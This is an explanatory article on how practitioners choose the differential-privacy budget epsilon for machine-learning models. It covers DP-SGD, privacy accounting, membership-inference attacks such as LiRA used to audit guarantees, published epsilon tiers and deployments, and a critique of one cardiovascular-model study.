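# Choosing the privacy budget epsilon for a specific model and dataset

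## What does epsilon promise, and how does an attack test that promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. The US Census Bureau has used it for tables from the 2020 census, and Apple, Google and Microsoft have used it to collect statistics about their users. In machine learning, the computation is training and the output is the trained model, which strangers may later query or download.

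The privacy budget, epsilon (ε), measures the strength of a model's privacy guarantee. A smaller epsilon gives stronger protection but requires more noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate. The mathematics doesn't determine which value to use, so whoever trains the model has to choose one. The value is also hard to interpret. A hospital can prove that it trained a model with an epsilon of 8 and still have little idea how likely an outsider is to find out that a particular patient's record was in the data. One way to estimate this is to attack the model as an outsider would and count how often the attack succeeds. Other attacks may succeed more often, up to the limit set by the proof.

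### The definition

The definition compares neighbouring datasets, which differ in one unit, such as one record or one person. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) treats two sets of labelled images as neighbours if one contains a single image and label that the other lacks. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) keeps the number of records fixed and swaps one record for another. A swap amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so an epsilon proved for removals and additions can be up to twice as large for swaps.

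Let M be a training procedure that uses some randomness. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality applies to any outcome of training, such as "the finished model is more than 99% confident about this patient's diagnosis". The probability of that outcome with the patient's record in the data is at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus a small allowance δ (delta). The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so leaving the record out cannot make any outcome much more likely either. Both datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the randomness in training.

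The factor e^ε grows fast, from about 1.1 at epsilon 0.1 to 2.7 at epsilon 1 and 2,981 at epsilon 8. At epsilon 8, an outcome that occurs once in 3,000 training runs without the record could occur in nearly every run with it.

Delta covers rare events in which the bound on the ratio fails. Abadi and colleagues prefer a delta below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Sarwate and colleagues illustrate why with a procedure that picks one record at random and publishes it in full, which satisfies the definition with a delta of 1/n. In a dataset of a million people, this procedure exposes someone every time it runs, even though each person's risk is one in a million.

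The inequality in the definition of differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including artificial ones that look nothing like the data at hand. It also has to hold whatever the attacker already knows. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* that the guarantee stands even against someone who has every record but one. Epsilon is therefore a property of the training procedure, not of a particular set of trained weights.

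### Private training, one step at a time

The standard way to train a neural network under this definition is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) on a batch of examples and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. A single unusual example can have a large gradient and so noticeably change the model. DP-SGD limits this influence by capping the size of each example's gradient, then adds random noise to obscure what remains.

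In each step of the algorithm of Abadi and colleagues, each of the N records enters a batch independently with probability q, so the batch holds L = qN records on average. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch and clips it, shrinking it to a threshold length C if it is longer than that. It then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum. The noise has standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier. Finally, the algorithm divides the noisy sum by L to get a noisy average gradient and moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

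Suppose there are 50,000 records, with q = 0.01, C = 1 and σ = 4, so L is 500. A gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.4 does not change. After division by 500, no record can shift the average by more than 0.002 in one step, which is a quarter of the noise's standard deviation of 0.008 in every direction. But training takes thousands of steps, and a record enters about one in a hundred of them, so these small effects can add up.

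A calculation called the privacy accountant tracks the total privacy loss. For any output, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under D to its probability under D′. A large positive loss means the output is strong evidence for D over D′. Losses add over successive steps. The 
simplest accountant uses the worst-case loss at every step, so k steps with a budget of ε each give a total of kε. Because each step uses fresh noise, the losses vary and partly cancel, and a long run of worst cases is very unlikely. Better accountants track the whole distribution of the loss, through its moments or by numerical methods, and give a much smaller total.

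The accountant calculates the theoretical epsilon, a proved upper bound on the privacy loss, from the noise multiplier (σ), the sampling rate (q), the number of steps and delta (δ). It doesn't use the content of the records or the finished model. The bound also depends on the proof used to derive it. For a training run with σ = 4, q = 0.01, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues obtained an epsilon of about 9.34 with the best earlier composition theorem and about 1.26 with their own accountant.

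Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, found a far wider spread when they trained a simple classifier on records of shopping habits. The same noise level gave an epsilon of 8,421 under the crudest accounting and 10 under a modern method. When two published epsilons were computed with different accounting methods, the difference between them may reflect the methods rather than the privacy of the models.

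### The membership-inference game

A membership-inference attack tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data, which is the least an outsider could hope to learn. The attacker must already hold the record, but *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to count a successful attack as a breach. Membership can itself be secret, as when the dataset is the group of patients in a study of a rare disease. Membership inference is also the simplest meaningful attack, so its success can be a sign of worse problems, such as the extraction of whole training records.

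*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) turned the attack into a game with a score, and later work has mostly kept its rules. A referee draws a training set from some population, trains a model on it, and flips a fair coin. The referee then picks a record from the training set if the coin lands heads, or draws a fresh record from the same population if it lands tails. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and must guess how the coin landed.

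The attacker's guesses over many rounds give two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members. Since the coin is fair, the share of correct guesses, called the attack success rate, is (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2. Blind guessing scores 0.5, and an attacker with a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 10% scores 0.6. Yeom and colleagues use TPR − FPR, which they call the membership advantage. In this example it is 0.2.

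Two attacks with the same average success rate can do very different damage to privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two attackers. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have a success rate of 50.05%, but the first destroys the privacy of a few people, while the second learns almost nothing about anyone.

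The problem also arises with real attacks. The simplest one guesses "member" whenever the model's error on a record is low. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and it had a success rate of 60%. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, its TPR was 0%. The attack could reliably recognise only non-members, because a record with a high error had almost certainly not been in the training set. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, which measures how many members an attack can identify while almost never mislabelling a non-member.

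### Shadow models and LiRA

The simple attack fails because it ignores how hard each picture is to classify. Suppose a model is 98% confident about a photograph of an aeroplane. Any decent model would be that confident about an easy picture without having seen it, but if the picture is strange, 98% is a strong hint that it was in the training data. The attacker needs to know what confidence to expect for that picture both from a model that trained on it and from one that didn't.

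*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that uses shadow models, which are models similar to the target that the attacker trains on data of their own choosing. Because the attacker trained the shadow models, they know which records were used to train them. They label the shadow models' outputs as coming from training records or from other records, train a classifier to distinguish the two, and then apply the classifier to the target model's outputs.

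Carlini and colleagues made the comparison separately for each record, using the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. In the online version, the attacker trains shadow models on random samples of data, half of them with the target record in their training set (the IN models) and half without it (the OUT models). The attacker takes each shadow model's confidence in the record's correct label, p, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out the values crowded near 0 and 1 so that each group roughly follows a bell curve. The attacker then fits a curve to each group, computes the same value for the target model, and divides the height of the IN curve at that value by the height of the OUT curve. If the ratio is above a threshold, the attacker classifies the record as a member. The attacker sets the threshold to keep the FPR as low as desired.

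Suppose the converted scores of the OUT models centre on 2 and those of the IN models on 5, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the target model gives 4.5. The IN curve is about 20 times as high as the OUT curve there, which is fairly strong evidence of membership. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a ratio test of this kind is the best possible test at any given FPR, provided that the two distributions are the true ones. LiRA only approximates them, because it reduces a whole model to its behaviour on one record and assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

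The online version takes a lot of compute because the attacker has to train new IN models for each new record. The offline version uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance, and measures how unlikely a confidence at least as high as the observed one would be if the record were not a member. In the example above, an OUT model would score 4.5 or more about 0.6% of the time. The offline version is only a little less accurate. On CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%, Carlini and colleagues measured a TPR of 7.1% offline and 8.4% online.

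Against models with no privacy protection, the online attack with 256 shadow models had a success rate of 63.8% on CIFAR-10 and 82.6% on CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with 100 classes. At an FPR of 0.001%, or one false accusation per 100,000 non-members, its TPR was 2.2% on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), LiRA is still widely regarded as the state of the art at very low FPRs among attacks that see only a model's outputs.

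### From epsilon to a limit on every attack

The definition of differential privacy and the membership game fit together almost at once. However an attack works, it sorts the possible trained models into those that lead the attacker to say "member" about the target record and those that do not. Call the first group S. Let D be a dataset with the target record and D′ its neighbour without it. Then the TPR is Pr[M(D) ∈ S], the FPR is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], and the definition reads

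TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Erlingsson and colleagues take the inequality in this form from earlier statistical work. Because it is linear, it still holds when averaged over many target records and training sets, and experiments measure such averages. An attacker who can inspect the model's weights faces the same limit as one who can only query it, because S can be any set of models.

The same argument applies to the guess "non-member", with D and D′ exchanged:

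1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz et al., 2013) shows that the converse also holds. A procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if all its tests obey these two constraints for all neighbouring datasets. Epsilon's guarantee can therefore be stated entirely in terms of an attacker's errors. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) recommends this reading to people with a background in statistics, who already know how to trade false positives against false negatives, the two errors that a trade-off curve plots against each other.

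A limit on the success rate follows from adding the two inequalities. Write a for the success rate, so that TPR + 1 − FPR equals 2a and FPR + 1 − TPR equals 2 − 2a. The sum is then 2a ≤ e^ε × (2 − 2a) + 2δ, and solving for a gives

a ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (1 + e^ε)

When delta is zero, this bound is e^ε / (1 + e^ε). *Bounding Membership Inference*, by Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), recounts how researchers reached it over a few years. The first bound, from Yeom and colleagues, was e^ε / 2, which exceeds 100% and so sets no limit once epsilon is above 0.69. Erlingsson and colleagues improved it to 1 − e^(−ε) / 2 for a delta of zero. Humphries and colleagues (2020) then arrived at the current formula in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*. At an epsilon of 1, the first bound sets no limit, the second is 81.6% and the third is 73.1%. An older claim about what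 a given epsilon allows may therefore rest on a looser formula.

The table gives the limits for a delta of zero.

| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest attack success rate | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.0011% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 0.0027% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 0.0074% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 54.6% | 0.055% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 3.0% |

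At epsilon 8 and an FPR of 1%, the first inequality would allow a TPR above 100%, so the TPR limit comes from the second inequality. A delta of 0.00001 would add 0.001 percentage points to the TPR limits, which is negligible except in the last column, where it is as large as the FPR.

The same guarantee can look weak or strong depending on the column. At epsilon 2, a possible success rate of 88.1% looks like weak protection. But an attacker who can tolerate only one false accusation per 100 non-members will catch at most 7.4% of the members, which many people would accept. At epsilon 4, that limit rises to more than half. Which column a team should care about depends on what an attacker would do with the guesses.

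The success rate also assumes that the attacker starts from even odds, which real attackers seldom do. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows more generally that, when delta is zero, access to the model can multiply the attacker's prior odds of membership by at most e^ε. An attacker who begins with a 1% suspicion that a person was in the data can reach at most 2.7% when epsilon is 1, and at most 96.8% when epsilon is 8. If the prior odds are even, the rule again gives e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar et al., 2022) derives directly from Bayes' rule.

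We can test the promise by comparing an attack's TPR with the limit the inequality sets. Suppose a team reports an epsilon of 2, and an attack on its training procedure reaches a TPR of 20% at an FPR of 1%, over enough trials to rule out luck. An epsilon of 2 limits the TPR to 7.4% at that FPR, so the reported epsilon must be wrong, perhaps because of a bug in the clipping or a mistake in the accounting. The team can use the same inequality to convert any attack result into an empirical epsilon, a lower bound on the privacy loss. An attack that stays below the limit is much weaker evidence, because a poor attack would stay below it even if the reported epsilon were wrong.

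### Large epsilons and failing attacks

Many private models have epsilons at the bottom of the table. Lowy and colleagues observe that industrial deployments often use values of 7 or more, and they call the guarantee at that level "essentially vacuous". At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to be right 9,997 times in 10,000. It still limits attacks substantially only at extremely low false positive rates.

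Attacks on such models nevertheless tend to fail. Erlingsson and colleagues ran a simple attack on a model with a theoretical epsilon of 10, and it had a TPR of 7.8% at an FPR of 5%, compared with 5% for random guessing. Stronger attacks have not done much better. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) tests LiRA and three newer attacks on models trained with DP-SGD at an epsilon of roughly 6 to 9, and all four perform close to random guessing. Carlini and colleagues found that clipping alone weakened LiRA considerably on CIFAR-10. With the larger clipping thresholds, adding a very small amount of noise reduced LiRA to chance, although the provable epsilon was still very large.

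On the unprotected CIFAR-10 models, LiRA reached a TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001%, which is already below the 3.0% that an epsilon of 8 allows. Those models would have passed the test without any privacy protection. The unprotected CIFAR-100 models, at 11.2%, would have failed it. At least at the error rates in the table, an epsilon of 8 therefore restricts what LiRA can do only on CIFAR-100.

A wide gap remains between the permitted success rate of 99.97% and the measured rate near 50%. Lowy and colleagues attribute it to the guarantee covering the worst case, whereas a practical attacker rarely knows all the other records and the dataset may be easier to protect than the worst one possible. If they are right, a model with an epsilon of 8 may leak very little. But the measured rate could also be near 50% because the model leaks a good deal and nobody has yet tried the attack that would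 reveal it.

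## How do practitioners choose epsilon now?

A team training a private model has to choose epsilon without knowing how much of the gap between the attacks epsilon permits and those measured in tests is real safety. Cynthia Dwork told Harvard's engineering school that a general audience's first question is always how to choose epsilon, although she regards the use of differential privacy as a policy decision. Teams commonly look for the smallest epsilon that still leaves the model useful, or copy a value someone else has published.

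### Fix delta, then bargain with accuracy

Delta comes first because the choice is almost automatic. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva et al., 2023), a practical guide to private training, recommends a delta well below 1/n, where n is the number of people, records or other units the guarantee protects. It gives 1/n^1.1 as an example. For a million records from a million different people, that is about 0.00000025, a quarter of 1/n. If the million records belong to 10,000 patients and the guarantee covers patients, n is 10,000 and delta is about 0.00004.

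Epsilon takes more work to choose, because lowering it reduces accuracy or requires more computation. The guide advises fixing two of epsilon, accuracy and computation, and optimising the third. For a fixed epsilon, a team first chooses the largest batch and the most passes over the data that its computing resources allow, and tunes the model without any privacy. It then turns on clipping, still without noise, and looks for the smallest clipping threshold that lowers accuracy only slightly. Next, it uses accounting software to find the noise multiplier that yields the target epsilon, and tunes the learning rate again with the noise on. If the model is still too inaccurate, the team can raise epsilon and try again.

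The epsilon a team settles on through such a search depends heavily on its computing resources. With a large dataset, doubling the batch size almost halves the noise in the average gradient at the same epsilon, although the benefit eventually runs out. A hospital with a large computing budget may therefore get a usable model at an epsilon of 3, while one with a smaller budget needs 9, even if their patients' records are equally sensitive.

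Searching for an epsilon also uses the private data. Suppose a team trains models at epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and keeps the one trained at 4. An epsilon of 4 covers only that run, but all four runs used the data, and simple addition gives a total of 15. Better accounting may lower the total. *How to DP-fy ML* recommends that teams state whether their epsilon covers the tuning or only the final run.

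### What privacy costs in accuracy

In image classification, the accuracy lost to private training pushes practitioners towards larger values of epsilon. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, the best non-private models reach about 90% accuracy. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* reports 39.2% for a fully private model with an epsilon of 8, which is already a weak guarantee.

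Private language models also lag behind ordinary ones. VaultGemma was at its release the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, according to The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI*. It has 1 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. *Setting ε is not the Issue* puts the lag at about five years, though it notes that one private language model has an epsilon of 2.

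Earlier results collected in *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) show how much the loss in performance depends on the way a team trains. The language model BERT, trained from scratch with an epsilon of 5.36, performed 14% worse in pretraining than the non-private version. T5 performed 34% worse at an epsilon of 6.06, although it matched the non-private version on its final tasks after fine-tuning without privacy. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on public text and used private data only for fine-tuning, lost about 3% at an epsilon of 6.7.

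Fine-tuning a public model is the easiest way to get reasonable accuracy at a reasonable epsilon, though the epsilon then covers only the fine-tuning data. *Setting ε is not the Issue* objects that the public and private datasets overlap in many experiments, such as those that pretrain a model on ImageNet and then fine-tune it "privately" on the similar pictures in CIFAR-10. If a private record also appears in the public data, the fine-tuning epsilon does not limit what the model learned from that copy. High accuracy in such experiments is also a poor predictor of accuracy for a hospital whose scans look nothing like the public pictures.

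### The three tiers

*How to DP-fy ML* sorts epsilons into three tiers for teams that want a target, and encourages them to use the lowest tier they can. The tiers assume that the guarantee covers everything a user contributed, or that each user contributed only one example.

An epsilon of up to 1 gives a strong guarantee. The definition alone justifies this tier, because e^ε is then at most about 2.7. But large models often lose too much accuracy at this level to be worth training.

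The next tier runs up to 10, and the guide calls this tier reasonable "for many applications". At an epsilon of 10, one person's data can multiply the probability of an outcome by 22,026, and the guide acknowledges that this is not a particularly strong guarantee. It supports the tier because complex models tend to remain usable at around 10, organisations have deployed systems with values of that size, and many practical attacks do badly against private training. The accounting may also overstate the privacy loss, since the usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the result of every training step, while most teams release only the final model.

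The first two reasons have little to do with risk. Complex models stay usable near 10 because they can tolerate the noise added at that level, and other organisations may have settled on similar values because they faced the same problem. The guide calls 10 a "currently undocumented but still widely used goal". The evidence from attacks is more relevant, but much of it concerns attackers who try to reconstruct whole records from limited knowledge of the data. The guide reports that an attacker who knows as much as the definition of differential privacy assumes can do almost as well as epsilon allows.

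The guide describes values above 10 as giving "weak to no formal privacy guarantees". It still recommends a large epsilon over none, partly because a team with a finite value can measure whether the next version is better. Large values can also help in practice. In one experiment a language model memorised significantly less even with an epsilon of a billion, and in another an epsilon of 320 made extracting training data 15 times less successful. But the guide says an epsilon in this range is not sufficient evidence of anonymity, and suggests further measures before release, such as testing the model with attacks or removing sensitive material from the training data.

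These tiers are useful as a rough vocabulary, but nothing in the mathematics changes at 10. Raising epsilon from 9 to 11 weakens the guarantee by the same factor as raising it from 2 to 4.

### Copied values and what they count

Copying a published epsilon is tempting because someone appears to have already thought it through. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* that the few public values are "becoming de facto benchmarks" for engineers. One source of these values is *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a blog post by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines. Altman and colleagues want a fuller public registry, and a version with over 30 entries was online by December 2025.

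In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) gave 16 practitioners an earlier prototype of the registry, which described 21 deployments, and asked them to plan a new deployment. The participants based their choices on similar deployments but differed on what made a deployment similar.

Epsilon values are comparable only if, among other things, they use the same privacy unit, which is what the guarantee protects. The unit can be a record, a person, a household, or one person's data for one day (a "user-day"). The table shows the different units used for the epsilon values that *How to DP-fy ML* reports.

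| Deployment | Epsilon | Privacy unit | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, data from phones and computers | 2 to 16 | One user's data for a day | One day |
| Facebook, changes in users' mobility | 2 | One user's data for a day | One day |
| Microsoft, private model training | 4 | All of a user's contributions in the period | Six months |
| Google's Gboard keyboard, Spanish word prediction | 8.9 | All training examples on a device | The training run |
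| US Census Bureau, demonstration data | 12.2 | A person | One release |

Apple's row is the easiest to misread because its epsilon covers only one day's data. *Setting ε is not the Issue* reports that Apple's first deployment advertised an epsilon of 1 but allowed a total of 16 per day, with a new budget each day. If a user keeps sending data, adding the daily budgets gives a limit of 112 after a week and 480 after 30 days. Even at 2 a day, the sum passes Gboard's 8.9 on the fifth day. Apple's 16 is therefore not directly comparable to the Census Bureau's 12.2, which limits what a person's answers can reveal through one release.

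The choice of unit also matters when no time is involved. If a guarantee protects single records with an epsilon of 1 and a patient has 20 records, the epsilon for the patient can be as high as 20. With text, the unit is often a fixed run of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. *How to DP-fy ML* warns that the same epsilon means substantially different things for runs of 32 and of 128 tokens, because a long letter may fill several short runs, each protected only separately. The BERT and T5 results above used runs of 128 and 626 tokens. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later guide to private synthetic data, calls the privacy unit "paramount" for understanding a guarantee.

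Two deployments can use the same privacy unit and still differ in whom people have to trust. Apple's devices add noise before the data leave them, so the guarantee holds against Apple. The Census Bureau sees the raw answers and adds noise before publication. *Setting ε is not the Issue* gives a rule of thumb for training with Gaussian noise: if each of n people sends an update with a local epsilon of ε, the epsilon against an observer who sees only the combined result is roughly ε/√n. With 10,000 people, a team could report the same noise as a local epsilon of 8 or as an epsilon of about 0.08 for the combined result.

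Delta can move the number as well. Google originally stated the Gboard guarantee in another form, zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose parameter ρ (rho) was 0.81. A standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With the same model and noise, this gives an epsilon of about 6.9 if delta is 10⁻⁵ and about 9.4 if delta is 10⁻¹⁰. *How to DP-fy ML* lists no delta for any deployment in the table, so a reader who copies one of its epsilons has an incomplete guarantee. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia et al., 2026), based on interviews with 12 experts, finds that organisations often do not fully disclose their guarantees.

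The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this kind of confusion in its Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST published the final version in March 2025. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone, and NIST says the guidelines should help organisations think more consistently about such claims.

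The NIST SP 800-226 guidelines arrange the parts of a privacy guarantee in a pyramid. Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a vendor's summary, describes epsilon and delta as the top layer. Below them come the privacy unit, the algorithm and its effects on usefulness and bias, the trust model, security, and the way the organisation collects data. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so a team that wants to borrow an epsilon needs to check the lower layers first. A value from a deployment whose privacy unit is a user-day is no precedent for a model whose unit has to be a patient, and no epsilon helps much if the raw records sit on an insecure server.

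### A heart-risk model with an epsilon of 13.4

Tertulino and Alencar (2026) combine these habits into an argument that sounds stronger than it is in *A robust framework for secure cardiovascular risk prediction*. They trained a small neural network to identify people at high risk of heart disease, using 30,000 synthetic patients divided among five simulated hospitals. The hospitals used federated learning, in which each one trains on its own records and sends only model updates to a central server. Each hospital also ran DP-SGD so that the updates would reveal less about its patients.

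The study measures accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of high-risk patients the model flags with the share of flagged patients who are in fact high-risk. A perfect score is 1.

| Noise multiplier | Epsilon | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 80.5 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 13.4 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 6.6 | 0.65 |

Tertulino and Alencar chose an epsilon of 13.4 and a delta of 0.00001. This epsilon is attractive because the model loses only 0.06 there, compared with 0.19 at 6.6, as the table shows. They argue that a strict epsilon would ruin the model, that 13.4 is low enough to stop the server from reconstructing patients' records, and that Apple and the Census Bureau use comparable values.

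The claim that an epsilon below 1 typically reduces a model of this kind to random guessing may be true, but the study tested nothing below 6.6. It also tested nothing between 6.6 and 13.4, so it didn't find the smallest useful epsilon even by its own standard. The training method matters too. At an epsilon of 13.4, simply averaging the hospitals' updates gave an F1 score of 0.72, while the study's preferred method gave 0.78. Further improvement in the method might make an epsilon of 10 or 8 workable.

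*How to DP-fy ML* gives some support to the point about reconstruction, citing experiments in which even epsilons between 100 and 10,000 made a reconstruction attack much less effective. But if reconstruction were the only concern, that evidence would justify an epsilon far above 13.4, so it can't explain why Tertulino and Alencar stopped there. They ran no attack of their own. Reconstruction also isn't the only concern in a hospital, where merely being in a dataset can reveal a diagnosis. An epsilon of 13.4 guarantees almost no protection against membership inference. By the inequality for true and false positives, an attacker who misidentifies one non-member in a million as a member could still identify up to 66% of the members.

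The appeal to precedent is the weakest part. Tertulino and Alencar give an epsilon of about 8 for Apple's keyboard and 17.14 for the 2020 census, but they cite a 2014 textbook for both, which can't contain either value because it predates Apple's deployment and the census. Even with correct citations, the comparison would be weak. Apple's budget resets every day, whereas the hospital figure covers 100 rounds of training on a patient's record. The Census Bureau chose its budget for publishing population statistics, which serve public purposes that a heart-risk model doesn't share. If anything, the most relevant published guidance counts against the choice, since 13.4 falls in the weakest privacy tier in *How to DP-fy ML*.

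Another problem is that Tertulino and Alencar calculated the 13.4 for a hospital with 6,000 patients, the average of the five, while their simulated hospitals have between 1,270 and 13,130. With batches of 32, a patient in the average hospital has a 0.5% chance of entering each batch, but a patient in the smallest hospital, a geriatric centre, has a 2.5% chance. The smaller hospital needs fewer steps for each pass over its data, which offsets part of the difference, but its patients still get less privacy from the random choice of batches.

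According to *How to DP-fy ML*, epsilon grows roughly in proportion to something between q√k and q²k, where q is the sampling rate and k is the number of steps. Going from 6,000 patients to 1,270 multiplies q√k by 2.2 and q²k by 4.7, so the epsilon for the geriatric centre would be at least 29. Tertulino and Alencar classify values above 20 as "vulnerable to membership inference attacks".

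## Why does the same epsilon carry different risks for different models and datasets?

If two hospitals each train a diagnostic model with an epsilon of 8, use the same delta, protect all of each patient's data, and do the accounting correctly, the usual objections to comparing epsilons don't apply. Their patients can still face very different risks. Epsilon limits the privacy loss in the worst case, and neither hospital is likely to have the worst possible dataset or face the best-informed attacker. Some training choices also change what a model memorises without changing epsilon, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters.

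### A worst case over all data

Randomised response, a survey method from 1965, makes the problem easy to see because it involves no model. To answer a yes-or-no question, each person tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. They therefore give the true answer 75% of the time and the false one 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1.

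*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* applies the method to questions with K possible answers. The person gives the true answer with probability

e^ε / (K − 1 + e^ε)

and otherwise picks one of the other answers at random. With two answers and e^ε = 3, this is the 75% of the coin tosses. Now suppose the question is which of 3,790 emoji the person used last. At the same epsilon, the probability of the true answer drops to 3/3,792, so 99.92% of the answers are wrong. For the truth to come out 75% of the time, e^ε has to be 3 × 3,789 = 11,367, which makes epsilon about 9.3.

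The yes-or-no survey with an epsilon of 1.1 and the survey with thousands of possible answers and an epsilon of 9.3 reveal the true answer equally often, though many practitioners would call 1.1 a strong guarantee and 9.3 a weak one. With an epsilon of 9.3, the yes-or-no survey would reveal the true answer 99.99% of the time. Epsilon limits how much more likely a reported answer is under one true answer than under another. When there are thousands of possible answers, that ratio can be large and still leave plenty of doubt about which one is true.

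The attacker's remaining doubt depends on what they already knew. Someone with no idea which emoji it was starts at odds of 1 to 3,789 and ends at 3 to 1. But someone who had already narrowed it down to two emoji, and sees one of them come back, ends at 11,367 to 1. The long list of emoji only protects against attackers who know little, so a guarantee that has to hold against every attacker can't rely on it.

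A trained model has far more possible outputs than a survey, and it is very hard to tell which of them come close to the worst-case ratio or how often they occur. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) requires the inequality of differential privacy to hold only for one fixed dataset and one fixed record. Each such pair then has its own epsilon, and the ordinary epsilon is the largest value over all possible pairs.

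### Records that lose less than the bound

The privacy accountant for DP-SGD can't compute these smaller values because it doesn't use the data. It treats every record's gradient as if its length equaled the clipping threshold C at every step.

Many gradients are shorter than the clipping threshold C, and the same noise hides them better than it hides gradients of length C. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) calculates a record's privacy loss in one training step by comparing the noisy sum of gradients with and without that record. For a fixed noise level and sampling rate, the loss depends only on the length of the record's clipped gradient. A gradient of length C/4 is hidden as well as a gradient of length C would be with four times the noise.

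A rough formula shows what this does to epsilon. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the approximation

ε ≈ q × √(T × ln(1/δ)) / σ

where q is the sampling rate, T the number of steps and σ the noise multiplier. Multiplying σ by four divides epsilon by four. So in a run where the accountant gives 8, a record whose gradients never exceeded a quarter of the threshold would have an epsilon of roughly 2.

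Yu and colleagues estimated an individual epsilon for every training record in several image datasets. They measured the length of each record's gradient three times per pass over the data and reused the latest measurement in between. For 1,000 records, the estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with exact values, even with less frequent measurements. On CIFAR-10, the individual epsilons ranged from 1.0 to the worst case of 7.8. The table compares CIFAR-10 with MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits.

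| Dataset | 10% of records are below | Median | 10% of records are above | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.71 | 6.73 | 7.82 | 5.94 |

About 35% of the CIFAR-10 records reached the worst case, but only about 3% of the MNIST records did. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model soon fits an easy dataset, which reduces its errors and therefore its gradients. The clipping threshold may also explain some of the difference. Yu and colleagues set it to 1 for CIFAR-10 and to the median gradient length at the start of training for MNIST, and a lower threshold allows less variation in the lengths of the clipped gradients.

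For the typical CIFAR-10 picture, the reduction in epsilon is small. An epsilon of 6.7 is still a weak guarantee, so short gradients can't be the main reason attacks on such models do little better than guessing.

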